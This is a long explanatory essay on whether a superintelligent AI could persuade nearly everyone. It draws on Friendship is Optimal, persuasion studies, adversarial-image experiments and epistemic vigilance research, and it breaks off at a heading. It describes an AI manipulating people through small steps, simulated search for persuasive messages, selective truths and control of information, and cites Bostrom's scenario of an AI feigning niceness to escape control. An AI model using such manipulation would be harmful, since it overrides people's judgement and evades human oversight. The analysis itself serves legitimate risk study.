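# Could a superintelligent AI persuade almost everyone?

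## What the question asks

Superpersuasion means persuasion clearly beyond what the most persuasive humans achieve. Researchers who study AI risk discuss it in connection with superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. An AI without a body needs machines it can control or people willing to act for it, so its power over the physical world depends partly on how well it can persuade people. Some writers expect a superintelligence to understand people well enough to talk nearly all of them into a radical change in how they live. Others think human minds resist influence too well for that, however clever the persuader. A third group thinks skill at argument matters less than whom people trust and how many people a system can reach.

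The 2012 novel *Friendship is Optimal*, by a writer who uses the name Iceman, presents a version of the first view. A programmer named Hanna builds an AI, Celest-AI, to run an online game based on the *My Little Pony* cartoons. Celest-AI's only goal is to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". It invents a way to move a person's mind into the game permanently, called uploading, which destroys the body. It may upload only people who have said or written that they agree. According to the plot guide in TV Tropes' *Friendship is Optimal*, the agreement need not be informed, and repeating the right words is enough even if the person is drunk.

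Within that rule the AI rarely lies, because people would stop trusting a known liar. It picks true or technically true statements for their effect and leaves out the rest. It also changes people's circumstances. Lars, who has grown rich from the game and despises ponies, sees his money lose value as more people leave for the game, and the AI seems to get him drunk before asking him to upload. Others reach that decision by small steps. David, lonely and unlucky in dating, plays the game, befriends a character, begins a romance with her and then uploads. Writers dispute whether a chain of such steps could lead any person to any choice. Most of humanity uploads, but the last man on Earth never agrees and dies human.

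A story is not evidence that any of this could happen. In *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), Iceman himself stressed how little the language models of that time resembled Celest-AI. They predicted the next word, and no part of them drew up competing plans and ranked them against a goal. His point concerns what such systems would aim at, not how persuasive they could become. On persuasion, the novel helps mainly because it specifies details that the question leaves open.

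### What changes the answer

One such detail is what people must be persuaded of. If a claim is true and anyone can check it, the evidence helps the persuader. An AI could presumably convince nearly every adult of a simple sum in five minutes. If a claim is false, the persuader must keep defending it, because any neighbour, newspaper or measurement may contradict it. A proposal to change one's life isn't itself true or false, so people must judge whether the change would be good for them as well as whether the claims supporting it are true.

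Uploading shows how hard that judgement can be. *MLP*, an essay on the cartoon and its fan fiction, reports that readers of the novel split about evenly between those who saw a utopia and those who saw a horrifying dystopia. A typical reaction was that the game would be hell but still better than the present world. These readers knew everything the AI hides from the characters. They had chosen to read pony fan fiction, so the split is weak evidence about people in general. Still, their reactions suggest that many people would refuse such an offer if it were described honestly, and that some would accept an offer they thought bad if they thought their present situation was worse.

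How many people must agree depends on how the change takes effect. If a vote binds everyone, a persuader needs half the voters plus one. Uploading takes effect person by person, so each holdout (someone who still refuses after every available attempt) counts as a failure. "Almost everyone" is also vague. In a city of a million adults, 90% agreement leaves out 100,000 people and 99.9% leaves out 1,000, and those last 1,000 probably differ from the people who agreed first.

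Celest-AI has decades to persuade people, while the AI in a laboratory study typically has a few minutes. A system with years to work can try again after a refusal, learn from it, and wait for an illness or a bereavement to change what the person wants. Over decades, people who refused die and children grow up seeing the change as ordinary, so the share in favour can rise even if no individual changes their mind.

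The means at the AI's disposal may matter most. *Artificial Influence* (2023), a paper on AI-driven persuasion, draws on work from 1953 in which the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues identified four things that decide whether persuasion works:

- the communicator, including their trustworthiness, apparent intentions, affiliations and ability to offer incentives such as money
- the content of the message, especially its power to stir emotion
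- the audience's own motives, abilities and wish to conform
- how long the response lasts

An AI that can only send text to a stranger directly controls the second item and little else. Celest-AI influences all of them. It offers perfect health, an end to ageing and, as the essay *varieties of doom* notes, a social circle designed for each person. It befriends people long before it asks them for anything. It also hacks the websites that host copies of Hanna's research and deletes them so that nobody else can build a rival AI from her work, which is a small example of controlling what others can know.

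Companies already build cruder systems that form relationships with people. *Artificial Influence* describes Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that Microsoft launched in China in 2014. Its designers tuned it for long conversations. By Microsoft's own figures, it averaged 23 exchanges per session, compared with nine in text conversations between humans, and reached 660 million users by 2020. These figures show that people will talk to such a system at length, but not what it could get them to do.

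Different settings of these variables give quite different answers to what sounds like one question:

| What the AI proposes | Share needed | Time | Means | How the answer looks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A simple sum | Nearly all adults | Five minutes | Words | Yes, without unusual skill |
| One side of a disputed policy | A majority of voters | Months | Words | Possible; human campaigns sometimes manage it |
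| A permanent and risky change of life | Nearly everyone | One conversation | Words | Very doubtful |
| The same change | Nearly everyone | Decades | Words, gifts, relationships, control of information | Open; this is the novel's case |

Much of the disagreement between optimists and sceptics about superpersuasion comes from the last two rows. A person can consistently reject the third row and take the fourth seriously.

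### Persuasion and its neighbours

Persuasion is changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication, without force. For example, a friend explains that the night train is cheaper than the flight and saves a hotel bill, and you book the train. The definition in *Artificial Influence* covers only beliefs and does not require intent. The paper's example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, which Google had not intended.

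Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning. For example, a seller invents another buyer who is coming at noon. Most manipulation happens through communication, so it counts as persuasion on these definitions. Whether a superintelligent AI could persuade almost everyone and whether it could do so honestly therefore need separate answers.

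Consent is a person's agreement to a change, as when a patient signs the form for a knee operation. Whether consent is valid depends on how the other party obtained it, and whether manipulation makes it invalid is a separate question.

Deference is accepting advice because the adviser has been right before, without weighing the argument. For example, a driver may follow her satnav down an unfamiliar lane without hearing any eloquent case for the route, because its directions have never been wrong.

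Trade means getting someone's agreement by giving them something in return. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, a philosophy paper, gives the example of someone who longs to own a first edition of Mill's *On Liberty*, which lets the book's owner ask a high price. The owner doesn't need to change any of the buyer's beliefs or desires. The paper compares this with a robber demanding a wallet, because a high price can superficially resemble a threat. One family of theories distinguishes the two using a baseline, which is the position the person was in, or had a right to be in, before the proposal. The robber's threat makes the victim worse off than that baseline, whereas a buyer who turns down the book loses nothing.

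Lars is a hard case for a baseline test because the result depends on which baseline is used. Refusing Celest-AI's offer would leave him no worse off than he was just before it was made. But he has lost a great deal compared with his life before Celest-AI began emptying the world of people, and Celest-AI caused that loss. TV Tropes notes that Celest-AI denies coercing him, under the definition of coercion in its programming.

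Some influence doesn't fit any of the five terms. The philosopher Lichtenberg (2016) describes nudging as arranging the setting of a decision so that people are more likely to decide one way, whether or not they notice. A canteen that puts fruit at eye level, for example, sells more of it without telling anyone anything. An AI that managed shops, feeds, calendars and prices could nudge people on a far larger scale.

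An AI might be unable to argue most people into a radical change but still get their consent through a mixture of trade, deference and changes to their circumstances. Someone can therefore predict that an AI could get this consent without predicting that it could do so by argument alone. Evidence about how persuasive AI-written arguments are tests the claim about arguing, but only part of the claim about consent.

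### How experiments measure a persuasive effect

Most experiments on persuasion measure something more modest than consent. The researchers recruit volunteers and divide them at random into two groups. One group talks with an AI, or reads a message it wrote, about some proposal, for instance that the city should ban cars from its centre. The other group, the control group, talks or reads about something unrelated. Everybody then marks their agreement with the proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. The persuasive effect is a subtraction:

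persuasive effect = average agreement in the treated group − average agreement in the control group

Suppose the treated group averages 56 and the control group 48. The effect is then 8 percentage points. Assignment is random, so the groups start out alike on average. A news story that shifts opinion that week shifts both groups, so subtracting one average from the other removes its influence.

If the researchers go back a month later and find averages of 52 and 48, the remaining effect is 4 points. Durability is the share of the original effect still present, in this case 4 ÷ 8, or 50%.

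The same average effect can come from very different changes in individual people. An effect of 8 points could mean that everyone in the treated group moved up by 8, in which case perhaps nobody moved far enough to act. It could also mean that eight people in a hundred went from total rejection to total agreement while the other 92 didn't move at all. Researchers call this variation between people heterogeneity. Neither result is close to persuading almost everyone, and a researcher can't determine from the average alone which one occurred.

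The scale also records answers, whereas consent to a radical change is an act with consequences. Hovland and his colleagues distinguished opinions, a person's usual answers to given questions, from attitudes, their inclinations to approach or avoid something. *Artificial Influence* treats shifts in attitude as more dangerous, because attitudes are closer to what people do. Someone may mark 90 for "I would be happier living abroad" and never move. Studies that count donations or signatures come closer to measuring consent, although giving up one's body is a much bigger decision than making a small donation.

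### Five levels of persuasive power

Percentage points are suited to comparing messages. In 2026, a contributor to online discussions of AI risk proposed a five-level scale, with the fourth level divided in two, for comparing an imagined superintelligence with known persuaders. The table lists each level and the contributor's main doubt about reaching it.

| Level | What the AI could do | Main doubt |
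| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Below human | Persuade people of some things, less well than a friend or a decent salesman | None; the author thinks AI is already there |
| 2. Ordinary human | Match a friend who badly wants something, or the best salesman at a local car dealer | Much human persuasion is exchange, and an AI has no money, status or company to give by default |
| 3. Charismatic leader | Match the most persuasive people in history and turn someone's life towards a new cause | Such leaders owed much to their moment and to the means of spreading their message |
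| 4a. Charismatic leader, personalised and at scale | Do the same to very many people at once, fitted to each | Religions and advertisers already tailor to groups, and going beyond about 100 types of person may add little |
| 4b. Truly hypnotic | Get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that look incomprehensible | Human hypnosis seems to need willing subjects, and may be mere playing along |
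| 5. Arbitrary control | Trigger any action the body can perform, through text or sound | Brains may be too chaotic or too costly to simulate, and a conversation may carry too little information |

The author guesses that level 4a is possible, would be surprised by anything above it, and would be very surprised by level 5. These are one person's judgements from a post written in a day. Nobody has tied the levels to measurements, so no one knows how many points on the 0 to 100 scale separate a good car salesman from a founder of a religion. The levels are still useful for locating a disagreement, since when two people both say they believe in superpersuasion, one may mean level 3 and the other level 5.

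Broad consent to a radical change, won mainly by talking, would need at least level 4a. A charismatic leader, at level 3, can get followers to reorder their lives, but such leaders have done this only to some people, in some places, some of the time. Broad consent would require doing it across a whole population whose members want and fear different things. Even 4a may not be enough, because the author defines it by an effect much stronger than ordinary mass persuasion, and such an effect could still leave a third of the population unmoved. If the change also went against what most people firmly want, and the AI had nothing to offer except words, it would take level 4b. Level 5 isn't relevant, because a person whose arm moves when a tone sounds has not agreed to anything.

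The AI would need a lower level of persuasive skill if it could rely on more than words. The scale's author suggests that an AI could gain great power over what people do without being an exceptional persuader if it ran a company or a government much better than any human could. People who had watched such a system succeed for twenty years might accept its next proposal even if it were no more persuasive than the car salesman at level 2.

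## The view that enough intelligence could move almost any mind

People who expect a superintelligence to be able to persuade nearly anyone usually reason from intelligence in general. They argue that humans dominate other animals by thinking better, so a mind that outclassed humans by a similar margin would find people about as easy to manage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended a version of this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Its sixth chapter lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world, including social manipulation, hacking and strategic planning. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, says an AI would use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and get people to do what it wanted.

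Bostrom says an AI has a superpower only if its ability in some area substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. To have a superpower in social manipulation, it would have to be more persuasive than all the parties, churches, advertisers and relatives arguing against it put together. Bostrom doesn't assume that an AI would start with this ability. One that was strong only at AI research could use that skill to give itself social skills. In his takeover scenario, the AI then plans in secret and pretends to be nice until it is ready to act.

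The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the assumption that more intelligence brings more power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans a spectacular gain in physical power. Davis replied, in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Bostrom compares the gap between a supercomputer and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, since an elephant has a far bigger brain but can't get mice to do anything in particular.

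Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on 25 October 2023 that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (post reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*). He thought this might have "some very strange outcomes", which Lee (2023), in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, reported as a warning. Altman gave no argument in the post and didn't specify which human persuaders AI would surpass or what it would persuade people of. If he is right about the order, people will be able to observe superpersuasion before anyone builds a superintelligence, which makes his forecast easier to check than Bostrom's.

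Altman returned to the subject in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, a 2025 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler. He repeated advice that had stuck with him: "Never ever let yourself believe that propaganda doesn't work on you." His adviser had added that the propagandists just hadn't found the right thing for him yet. Cowen answered that, as a professor, he found people pretty hard to persuade. The advice may be wise, but examples of people resisting propaganda can't count against it, because someone who resists a thousand messages may still give in to the next. Showing that the right message exists requires some explanation of how an AI would find it.

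### Why flat claims of impossibility deserve suspicion

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, thinks people are too quick to call things impossible when they can't see how to do them. His favourite examples come from computer security. Researchers recovered a 378-bit secret key from a Samsung Galaxy S8 by using an iPhone 13 to film the power light on a pair of speakers connected to the same USB hub. Most people would say this couldn't be done. A processor draws slightly more or less power depending on the key it is using, and those changes made the speakers' light flicker. The flicker is much too fast to capture at 60 frames a second, but a phone camera reads its sensor line by line, so it samples the light far more often.

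In another example, called Rowhammer, a program can change memory that it was proven never to write to. The proof assumes that the chips behave as their designers intended, but accessing some memory cells in a fast enough pattern can disturb the electrical charge in the cells next to them and change what they store. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't cover everything that the hardware can do.

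Yudkowsky asks people to look at a human brain the way a security expert looks at software, as a system of parts with many routes through it. An expert might ask whether the system ever accepts a conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises or passes a bad idea on to another system, and every human brain does both. He thinks determination to say no wouldn't fix this, because the AI may want something other than a yes. For example, it could let a stubborn man win the argument and conclude that he can safely talk to it for as long as he likes.

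This argument counters the claim that superpersuasion is certainly impossible, but it helps much less in estimating how likely it is. Yudkowsky picked attacks that worked, and a fair count would also include things that people called impossible and that stayed so, such as perpetual motion. He does accept some limits. He thinks that even a superintelligence couldn't travel faster than light, because physics forbids it and the sky shows no sign that anyone has, but no comparable law of nature protects human minds.

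Security researchers also have advantages that a persuader lacks. They can buy ten identical phones and repeat a failed attack all week. Even with these advantages, the attack on the Samsung needed the phone to keep using its key for about an hour. People differ from one another, and they remember earlier attempts to persuade them. Supporters of this view often cite role-plays in which one person, acting as a confined AI, tries to talk another into releasing it. The players have not published the transcripts, and the games are weak evidence.

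Three more specific arguments describe how an AI might actually do it.

### Small steps

1. Nobody's beliefs and preferences are fully consistent with one another.
2. Where two of them conflict, a persuader can point out the conflict and influence which one the person gives up.
3. Each change leaves a slightly different person, who will accept some steps that the earlier person would have refused.
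4. A persuader that plans far enough ahead can choose the steps so that they end where it wants.
5. Therefore, such a persuader could lead almost anyone to almost any position, with the person agreeing at every step.

Some readers of *Friendship is Optimal* have argued this way about Lars, the character who despises ponies. They compare the process to a word ladder, a puzzle in which each word differs from the last by one letter: cold, cord, card, ward, warm. Similarly, suppose a woman would refuse at once if a company offered to run her household. But she worries about her elderly mother, who lives with her, so she accepts a sensor that reports falls. After two false alarms, she adds a camera so she doesn't have to rush home from work. Then she lets the system order her mother's medicine, then the food, and after a year it pays the bills. She had a reason for each decision and would still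 defend all of them.

The weak point is the inference that someone who can exploit a person's inconsistencies can also control where that person ends up. The money pump is a standard example in philosophy and economics of exploiting inconsistent preferences. A man prefers juice to tea, coffee to juice, and tea to coffee, and will pay 10p for each swap. He starts with tea, makes three swaps, and has tea again and 30p less. The trader has profited from his inconsistency without giving him any new preference. Word ladders, which turn one word into another by changing a letter at a time, are also limited in where they can lead. No common English word is one letter away from "aloof", so a ladder of common words can't reach it.

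A person could be like that too. Someone might enjoy his life, want to go on enjoying it in the same way, and be glad that he wants this. A new fact would change his mind only if it bore on something he already cared about. Critics of the small-steps argument think Lars could be such a man. Its defenders reply that no real person's wishes are so consistent, that everyone has many wishes they are barely aware of, and that different circumstances bring out different ones. This seems right about most people, but a woman can have contradictory opinions about taxes, religion and her brother and still have a completely settled view about giving up her body. To change that view, the persuader needs an inconsistency that bears on it, and the argument shows only that she has inconsistencies.

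People also refuse steps because of where they lead. A man who used to drink heavily turns down the first glass because he remembers what came after it. The usual philosophical example is Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want to kill people now. A fair objection is that this protects people only from changes they can foresee, and a very intelligent persuader would choose steps that seem to lead nowhere in particular. The example of the woman with the fall sensor shows how this could happen. But people also have defences that don't require foresight. Some never sign anything on the day they first hear of it. Others have a friend who visits after six months and asks why they have changed so much.

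A long chain of steps also gives a person many chances to stop. If a plan needs 50 steps and the person accepts each with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, the chance of completing it is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%. At 99% per step it is 61%, and at 99.9% it is 95%. A patient persuader could improve these odds by preparing a second attempt for every step the person refuses. If each attempt independently has a 95% chance of success, the chance of completing the plan rises from 8% to 88%. Real refusals are probably not independent, though. Someone who has just said no may become suspicious of the next request, or may feel guilty and say yes to it.

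Even if the method worked, people would disagree about whether it was legitimate. One side of the argument about Lars would let a persuader offer facts, arguments or a conflict between the person's own values, since these leave him recognisably the same person. It would forbid humming a tune that happens to scramble a preference. The other side doubts that anyone could write this rule precisely enough to bind a much more intelligent system, which might reach the same result through steps that the rule allows. A ban on manipulation might then change how the system persuades people without changing how many eventually agree.

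### Simulate and search

To lead someone by small steps, an AI would need to know which steps that person would accept. It could find out by trying steps on the person, but each failure might put them on guard. The second argument is that the AI could make its mistakes where the person wouldn't see them.

1. What a person does next depends on the state of their brain and on what reaches it.
2. With enough information about someone, an AI could build a model that predicts how they would respond to a message.
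3. It could test huge numbers of messages on the model without the person seeing any of the failures.
4. Some of those messages would work much better than anything a human persuader would think of.
5. Therefore, the AI could find a message that moves the person, and send only that one.

At every turn of a conversation, the AI would draft a thousand replies, test each on its model of the person, send the best one, and use the person's answer to correct the model.

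A simple calculation shows what the search would gain. Suppose that possible messages differ in their true effect on a person, and that these effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points on the 0 to 100 agreement scale. The AI drafts *n* messages at random and sends the one that its model rates highest. On average, the improvement over a randomly chosen message is

gain = *r* × 3 × *m*(*n*)

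Here *r* is the correlation between the model's predictions and the true effects, so 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means predictions no better than guessing. The term *m*(*n*) is the average value of the largest of *n* random draws from a standard bell curve.

| Messages tested | *m*(*n*) | Gain with a perfect model (*r* = 1) | Gain with a weak model (*r* = 0.3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.5 | 4.6 points | 1.4 points |
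| 1,000 | 3.2 | 9.7 points | 2.9 points |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 14.6 points | 4.4 points |

The spread of 3 points is an assumption, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. Testing a million messages instead of a thousand raises the gain by only half, while using a model that predicts three times as well triples the gain. Under these assumptions, more computing power adds little, and most of the benefit comes from understanding the person. A superintelligence would do better than the table suggests if it improved promising drafts instead of writing at random, or if a few rare messages worked far better than a bell curve allows. The argument holds only if at least one of those conditions is true and the model is also good.

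Experiments can partly settle how well anyone can predict an individual, but critics offer three reasons to think that an AI's model of a person could never be good enough. The first is that brains may be chaotic, like the weather. Forecasters can't say whether it will rain on a given afternoon two months away, because tiny errors in their measurements grow until the forecast is useless. Chaos would be a serious problem for an AI trying to script an hour of conversation in advance, or to make someone's arm move by playing a tone. It is less of a problem for ordinary persuasion, because the AI could adjust after each reply, as a sailor corrects her course after gusts she couldn't predict. It would lose this advantage if it had to persuade with a single message.

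Another objection is that simulating a brain in enough detail might be beyond any computer, even one that does its own thinking very efficiently. The defenders have a good answer, which is that a cruder model might be enough. A sister can often tell which remark will make her brother lose his temper without simulating his neurons. However, crude models rely on what people have done before. Nobody's past behaviour shows how they respond to an offer of uploading, so the model would probably be least reliable about the decisions that matter most here.

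The last objection is that conversation is too narrow a channel. A chess program far better than any human will lose to a mediocre player if it has only half its pieces, and an AI that can send only 500 words may be in a similar position. English text carries very roughly one bit per character, so 500 words carry about 3,000 bits. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion neural connections, and a message of that length could specify new states for only a tiny fraction of them.

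An AI may not need to convey much information to change what someone does. "Your daughter is in hospital" has 28 characters and would make most parents drop whatever they were doing. The message can be this short because the parents already know what a hospital is and love their daughter. A limit on how much information an AI can convey to a person is therefore a strong objection to the idea that it could install a goal unrelated to what the person already wants, but a weak objection to the idea that it could trigger a response the person already has.

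The AI also has to learn about the person, and people who write similar messages may have quite different minds. Similarly, two computers can show the same picture while one runs Windows and the other Linux, and an attack designed for one will usually fail on the other. The AI can learn more over time. Someone who writes 1,000 words a day to an assistant for ten years produces about 22 million characters. By the same rough measure, this is under 3 megabytes, about as much as one phone photograph. That is tiny compared with a brain, but much of it might be about what the person wants and fears. The objection is therefore weaker for an AI that has been someone's companion for many years than for one that has a single short conversation with a stranger.

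### Adversarial inputs

The third argument looks for shortcuts, meaning inputs that produce a response without giving the person a reason for it.

1. Systems that learn from examples respond in strange ways to some inputs, including inputs that look ordinary.
2. Human brains learn from examples.
3. Therefore, human brains probably have such inputs too.
4. A superintelligence could find them and deliver them as text, sound or pictures.
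5. Therefore, it could get responses from people that their own judgement would have rejected.

The evidence for the first premise comes mainly from image recognition. A neural network that classifies pictures gives each possible label a probability. An attacker with access to the network can calculate how a small change to each pixel would shift those probabilities, then slightly adjust thousands of pixels to make a wrong label more likely. A picture of an elephant altered this way still looks like an elephant to a person, but the network gives the label "clock" a high probability. Researchers call these changes adversarial perturbations. Other networks, including some with a different design, often mislabel the same altered picture.

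Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested whether pictures altered to fool machines also affect people. In their first experiment, 38 people saw each picture very briefly and then chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The researchers had altered some pictures to push a group of neural networks towards the wrong label. In the comparison pictures, they turned the same alterations upside down, which keeps the amount of change the same but mostly removes its effect on the networks. People chose the wrong label more often when the alterations were the right way up, by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval).

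The alterations may have produced that result simply by covering up important parts of the picture. The researchers accepted that this might account for some of the effect. The alterations were fairly large, up to 32 steps on the 0 to 255 scale that records each pixel's colour. Even with unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, people made errors on 13.5% of the altered pictures, compared with 8.9% of the controls.

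Three further experiments, each with just under 400 people, dealt with the problem with smaller changes and no time limit. People saw two nearly identical versions of one picture and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. In the most telling experiment, the original picture showed neither a sheep nor a chair, and the researchers had altered one copy to look more like a sheep to a network and the other to look more like a chair. People still chose the copy that the networks favoured 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. In the other two experiments, the differences from chance were 3 to 5 points and 5 to 7 points. The effect grew with the size of the alteration, which ranged from 2 to 16 steps.

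The third step of the argument has some support, because people and machines share at least a slight sensitivity to the same hidden patterns. But the effect is far stronger on machines. The alteration determines how the network classifies the picture, whereas a person looking normally sees an elephant and ignores the alteration. Veerabadran and colleagues could detect the human effect only by flashing the picture or by asking a question whose answer wasn't in it.

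Earlier evidence on how much people and networks agree is mixed. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* re-examined a study in which people had seemed able to guess how a network would label strange pictures. One picture, which the network labelled a volcano, showed a fluorescent orange curve. To test whether the agreement depended on the other answers on offer, the new experiment asked people to choose between volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp, all of which can contain a shape like that. Veerabadran and colleagues report that the paper concluded the agreement is weak and depends on the choice of pictures and the design of the experiment. A different team trained a network to match the responses of face-selective neurons in macaque monkeys, then used it to alter pictures of faces. Monkeys and people both responded as the network predicted, although the changes were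 large enough to notice.

Researchers could try the same method on choices. In a simple game, a player would repeatedly press one of two buttons and sometimes win a small reward. One network would learn to imitate how people play. A second program would then practise on the imitation, deciding when each button gives a reward, until it could steer the imitation towards the left-hand button. If the program could steer real players too, this would show on a small scale that simulating people and searching for what moves them can work. But the program wouldn't have to convince the players of anything, because it would control the rewards and they would have little reason to care which button they pressed.

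Changing a considered belief is much harder than influencing which button or picture someone chooses. Someone deciding whether to emigrate has her own reasons, spends weeks on the decision, talks to her husband and can change her mind. An effect like the 5-point lean in choices between two nearly identical pictures could easily disappear during that process. Language also makes the attack harder because a reader sees every word, whereas an attacker can change ten thousand pixels by amounts too small to notice. The attacker also can't inspect the connections in the reader's brain and has to practise on a substitute. Image networks were the substitutes in the picture experiments, and language models might serve as substitutes for readers because they learn from human writing. This is probably the most promising route for the argument, but the picture experiments can't test it.

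Defenders can also point to inputs that already bypass judgement. Flashing lights cause seizures in some people with epilepsy, and slot machines keep people playing long after they meant to stop. But each of these inputs triggers one particular response, and only in some people. Choosing which response to trigger is much harder. Scientists have started and stopped seizures in rats by activating selected neurons, but they had to put light-sensitive proteins into the animals' brains and shine light directly on the tissue. A seizure is also a breakdown of normal activity, which is probably far easier to cause than a specific new belief that still makes sense to the person the next morning.

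## The view that persuasion has a low ceiling, however clever the persuader

Sceptics about superpersuasion can accept that an AI might become far more intelligent than any person, but they think its persuasive power is limited by the listener, who can ignore, doubt or refuse whatever it says. The economist Bryan Caplan was confident that the greatest intelligence in the universe couldn't find ten words that would make him kill himself: "I don't care how good your words are. Words don't work that way."

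Caplan picked an extreme act and a very short message, so even people who expect superpersuasion could agree with him about this case. A short message like the one about the daughter in hospital can change what a person does, but only because it bears on what he already wants. Caplan seems to think more broadly that words supply information and reasons, and the listener decides what to do with them. Whether this protects people from a very clever speaker depends on how they decide.

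### How people check what others tell them

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) gave that name to the mental checks people use to decide whom and what to believe. They reasoned that a speaker gains by saying whatever has the effect she wants, true or false, while a listener usually gains only if what he hears is true. If listeners believed everything, speakers would lie so often that listening would soon stop being worth the effort. People still listen, so they must be able to sort good information from bad well enough to benefit on average. In *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, Sperber (2013) argued that speakers are honest largely because of these checks.

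People can be vigilant and still trust others a great deal. Sperber and colleagues compare vigilance to walking down a crowded street. People trust strangers not to walk into them, but they casually watch where everyone is going and look more carefully when somebody staggers.

Suppose a man knocks on a woman's door and says that the water company is about to cut off her street for three days, and that he has bottled water for sale in his van. To understand him, she has to work out what would follow if he were right, so she briefly treats the claim as true without yet accepting it. This brings a few related beliefs to mind, such as that the company normally sends a letter first, and she notices if the claim conflicts with one of them. She also judges, often without being aware of it, whether the man is competent, meaning that he is in a position to know about the water supply, and benevolent,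 meaning that he intends to tell her the truth. She has reason to doubt his benevolence because he is selling water.

When a speaker's claim conflicts with a listener's belief, her response depends on how much she trusts the speaker and how firmly she holds the belief. If she doesn't trust him, she can reject the claim. If she trusts him and holds her belief weakly, she changes the belief, as you would if you had guessed that someone was in his early twenties and he told you he was 29. If she is confident of both, she has to give something up, and people probably make the smallest revision that removes the conflict. It is usually easier to doubt a stranger than to abandon a belief on which many others depend, so rejecting the claim is the natural default when she is unsure.

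The checks appear early in life. Three-year-olds prefer to learn from people who mean well and have been right before, and four-year-olds expect a dishonest person to tell them false things. Mercier (2017) reviewed the experimental evidence in *How Gullible Are We?* and concluded that the checks work well in adults too.

Some older experiments seemed to show the opposite. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues gave people sentences about words in the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", and followed each with a signal indicating whether it was true. Participants distracted during the signal tended to remember false sentences as true, as if belief came automatically and doubt took effort. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. In 2005, other researchers ran a similar experiment with sentences whose falsity would matter,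 such as "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic belief disappeared.

The same theory also suggests where a very capable persuader might succeed. People are bad at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even with training and even when the speaker is a three-year-old. They judge whether a face looks trustworthy within a tenth of a second. An AI with a pleasant voice and no nervous habits would have little trouble passing either test. People's ability to check what a speaker says is also limited, because they use only the few beliefs that come to mind, and the speaker can influence which ones do.

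In an example from Sperber and colleagues, Andy tells Barbara that their friend Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend. Barbara thinks he does, but she expects Andy to disagree if she says so. Instead she remarks that Steve has been going to New York a lot lately. Andy accepts this and can see for himself that it suggests Steve has a girlfriend. Sperber and colleagues argue that people evolved the ability to reason mainly for exchanges like this one, so that speakers could convince wary listeners and listeners could tell good arguments from bad. A superintelligence would presumably find the right remark far more often than Barbara. But it would still need a remark that the listener accepts and that supports the conclusion, and for a conclusion such as "I should give up my body" there may not be one.

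Vigilance can fail. A leading defender of the vigilance theory once gave twenty euros to a stranger who claimed to be a hospital doctor without his wallet. People's checks may also be less reliable on subjects our ancestors didn't need opinions about, such as the shape of the Earth or how to run a large economy. Sceptics expect that when people get such subjects wrong, they will mostly do so by rejecting good advice, as some do with vaccines. If the sceptics are right, an AI would struggle to persuade people to accept something new even if its offer were honest and good.

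### Whether evolution has left room for better persuaders

These checks would keep the ceiling low only if they also worked against speakers much better than any human. One argument that they would is evolutionary. For a very long time, people who could win allies and mates by talking left more descendants, and so did people who were hard to fool. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay about how an AI might gain political power, reasoned that natural selection has therefore optimised the human mind heavily for persuasion, but not for mathematics. The commenter concluded that AI should become superhuman at mathematics long before persuasion, but then had doubts because language models already seemed fairly persuasive.

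This order, the opposite of the one Sam Altman forecast, has some support from robotics. Engineers found chess easier for machines than walking over rough ground, which animals have been evolving to do for hundreds of millions of years. But an argument about which abilities machines gain first doesn't establish a ceiling. Natural selection made horses good at running, but a motorcycle is still faster. Human persuaders are also limited by a brain small enough to pass through the birth canal and by having one lifetime to practise. It would be a strange coincidence if the best possible persuader fit within those limits. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor nevertheless predict that AI will improve little on trained humans, at least at persuading people to act against their own interests.

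How people evolved to resist persuasion matters more to the sceptics' case than how they evolved to persuade. But animals evolve defences against the predators they meet. The dodo had no fear of sailors because nothing on Mauritius had hunted it. People's defences evolved against persuaders who got tired, forgot what they had said, and lived close enough for a lie to damage their reputation. An AI that speaks privately to each person and remembers everything would be a new kind of persuader.

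People can also adapt much faster than their genes change. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reports a conversation in which the essayist's friend said that an attacker can suddenly take control of an operating system, whereas people in a society notice that something odd is happening and push back. Many people who would have answered the first email from a foreign prince now delete such messages unread. This kind of defence needs a few early victims who realise what happened and tell others, so it works best against a persuader that is in a hurry or makes mistakes.

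### Campaigns and advertisements

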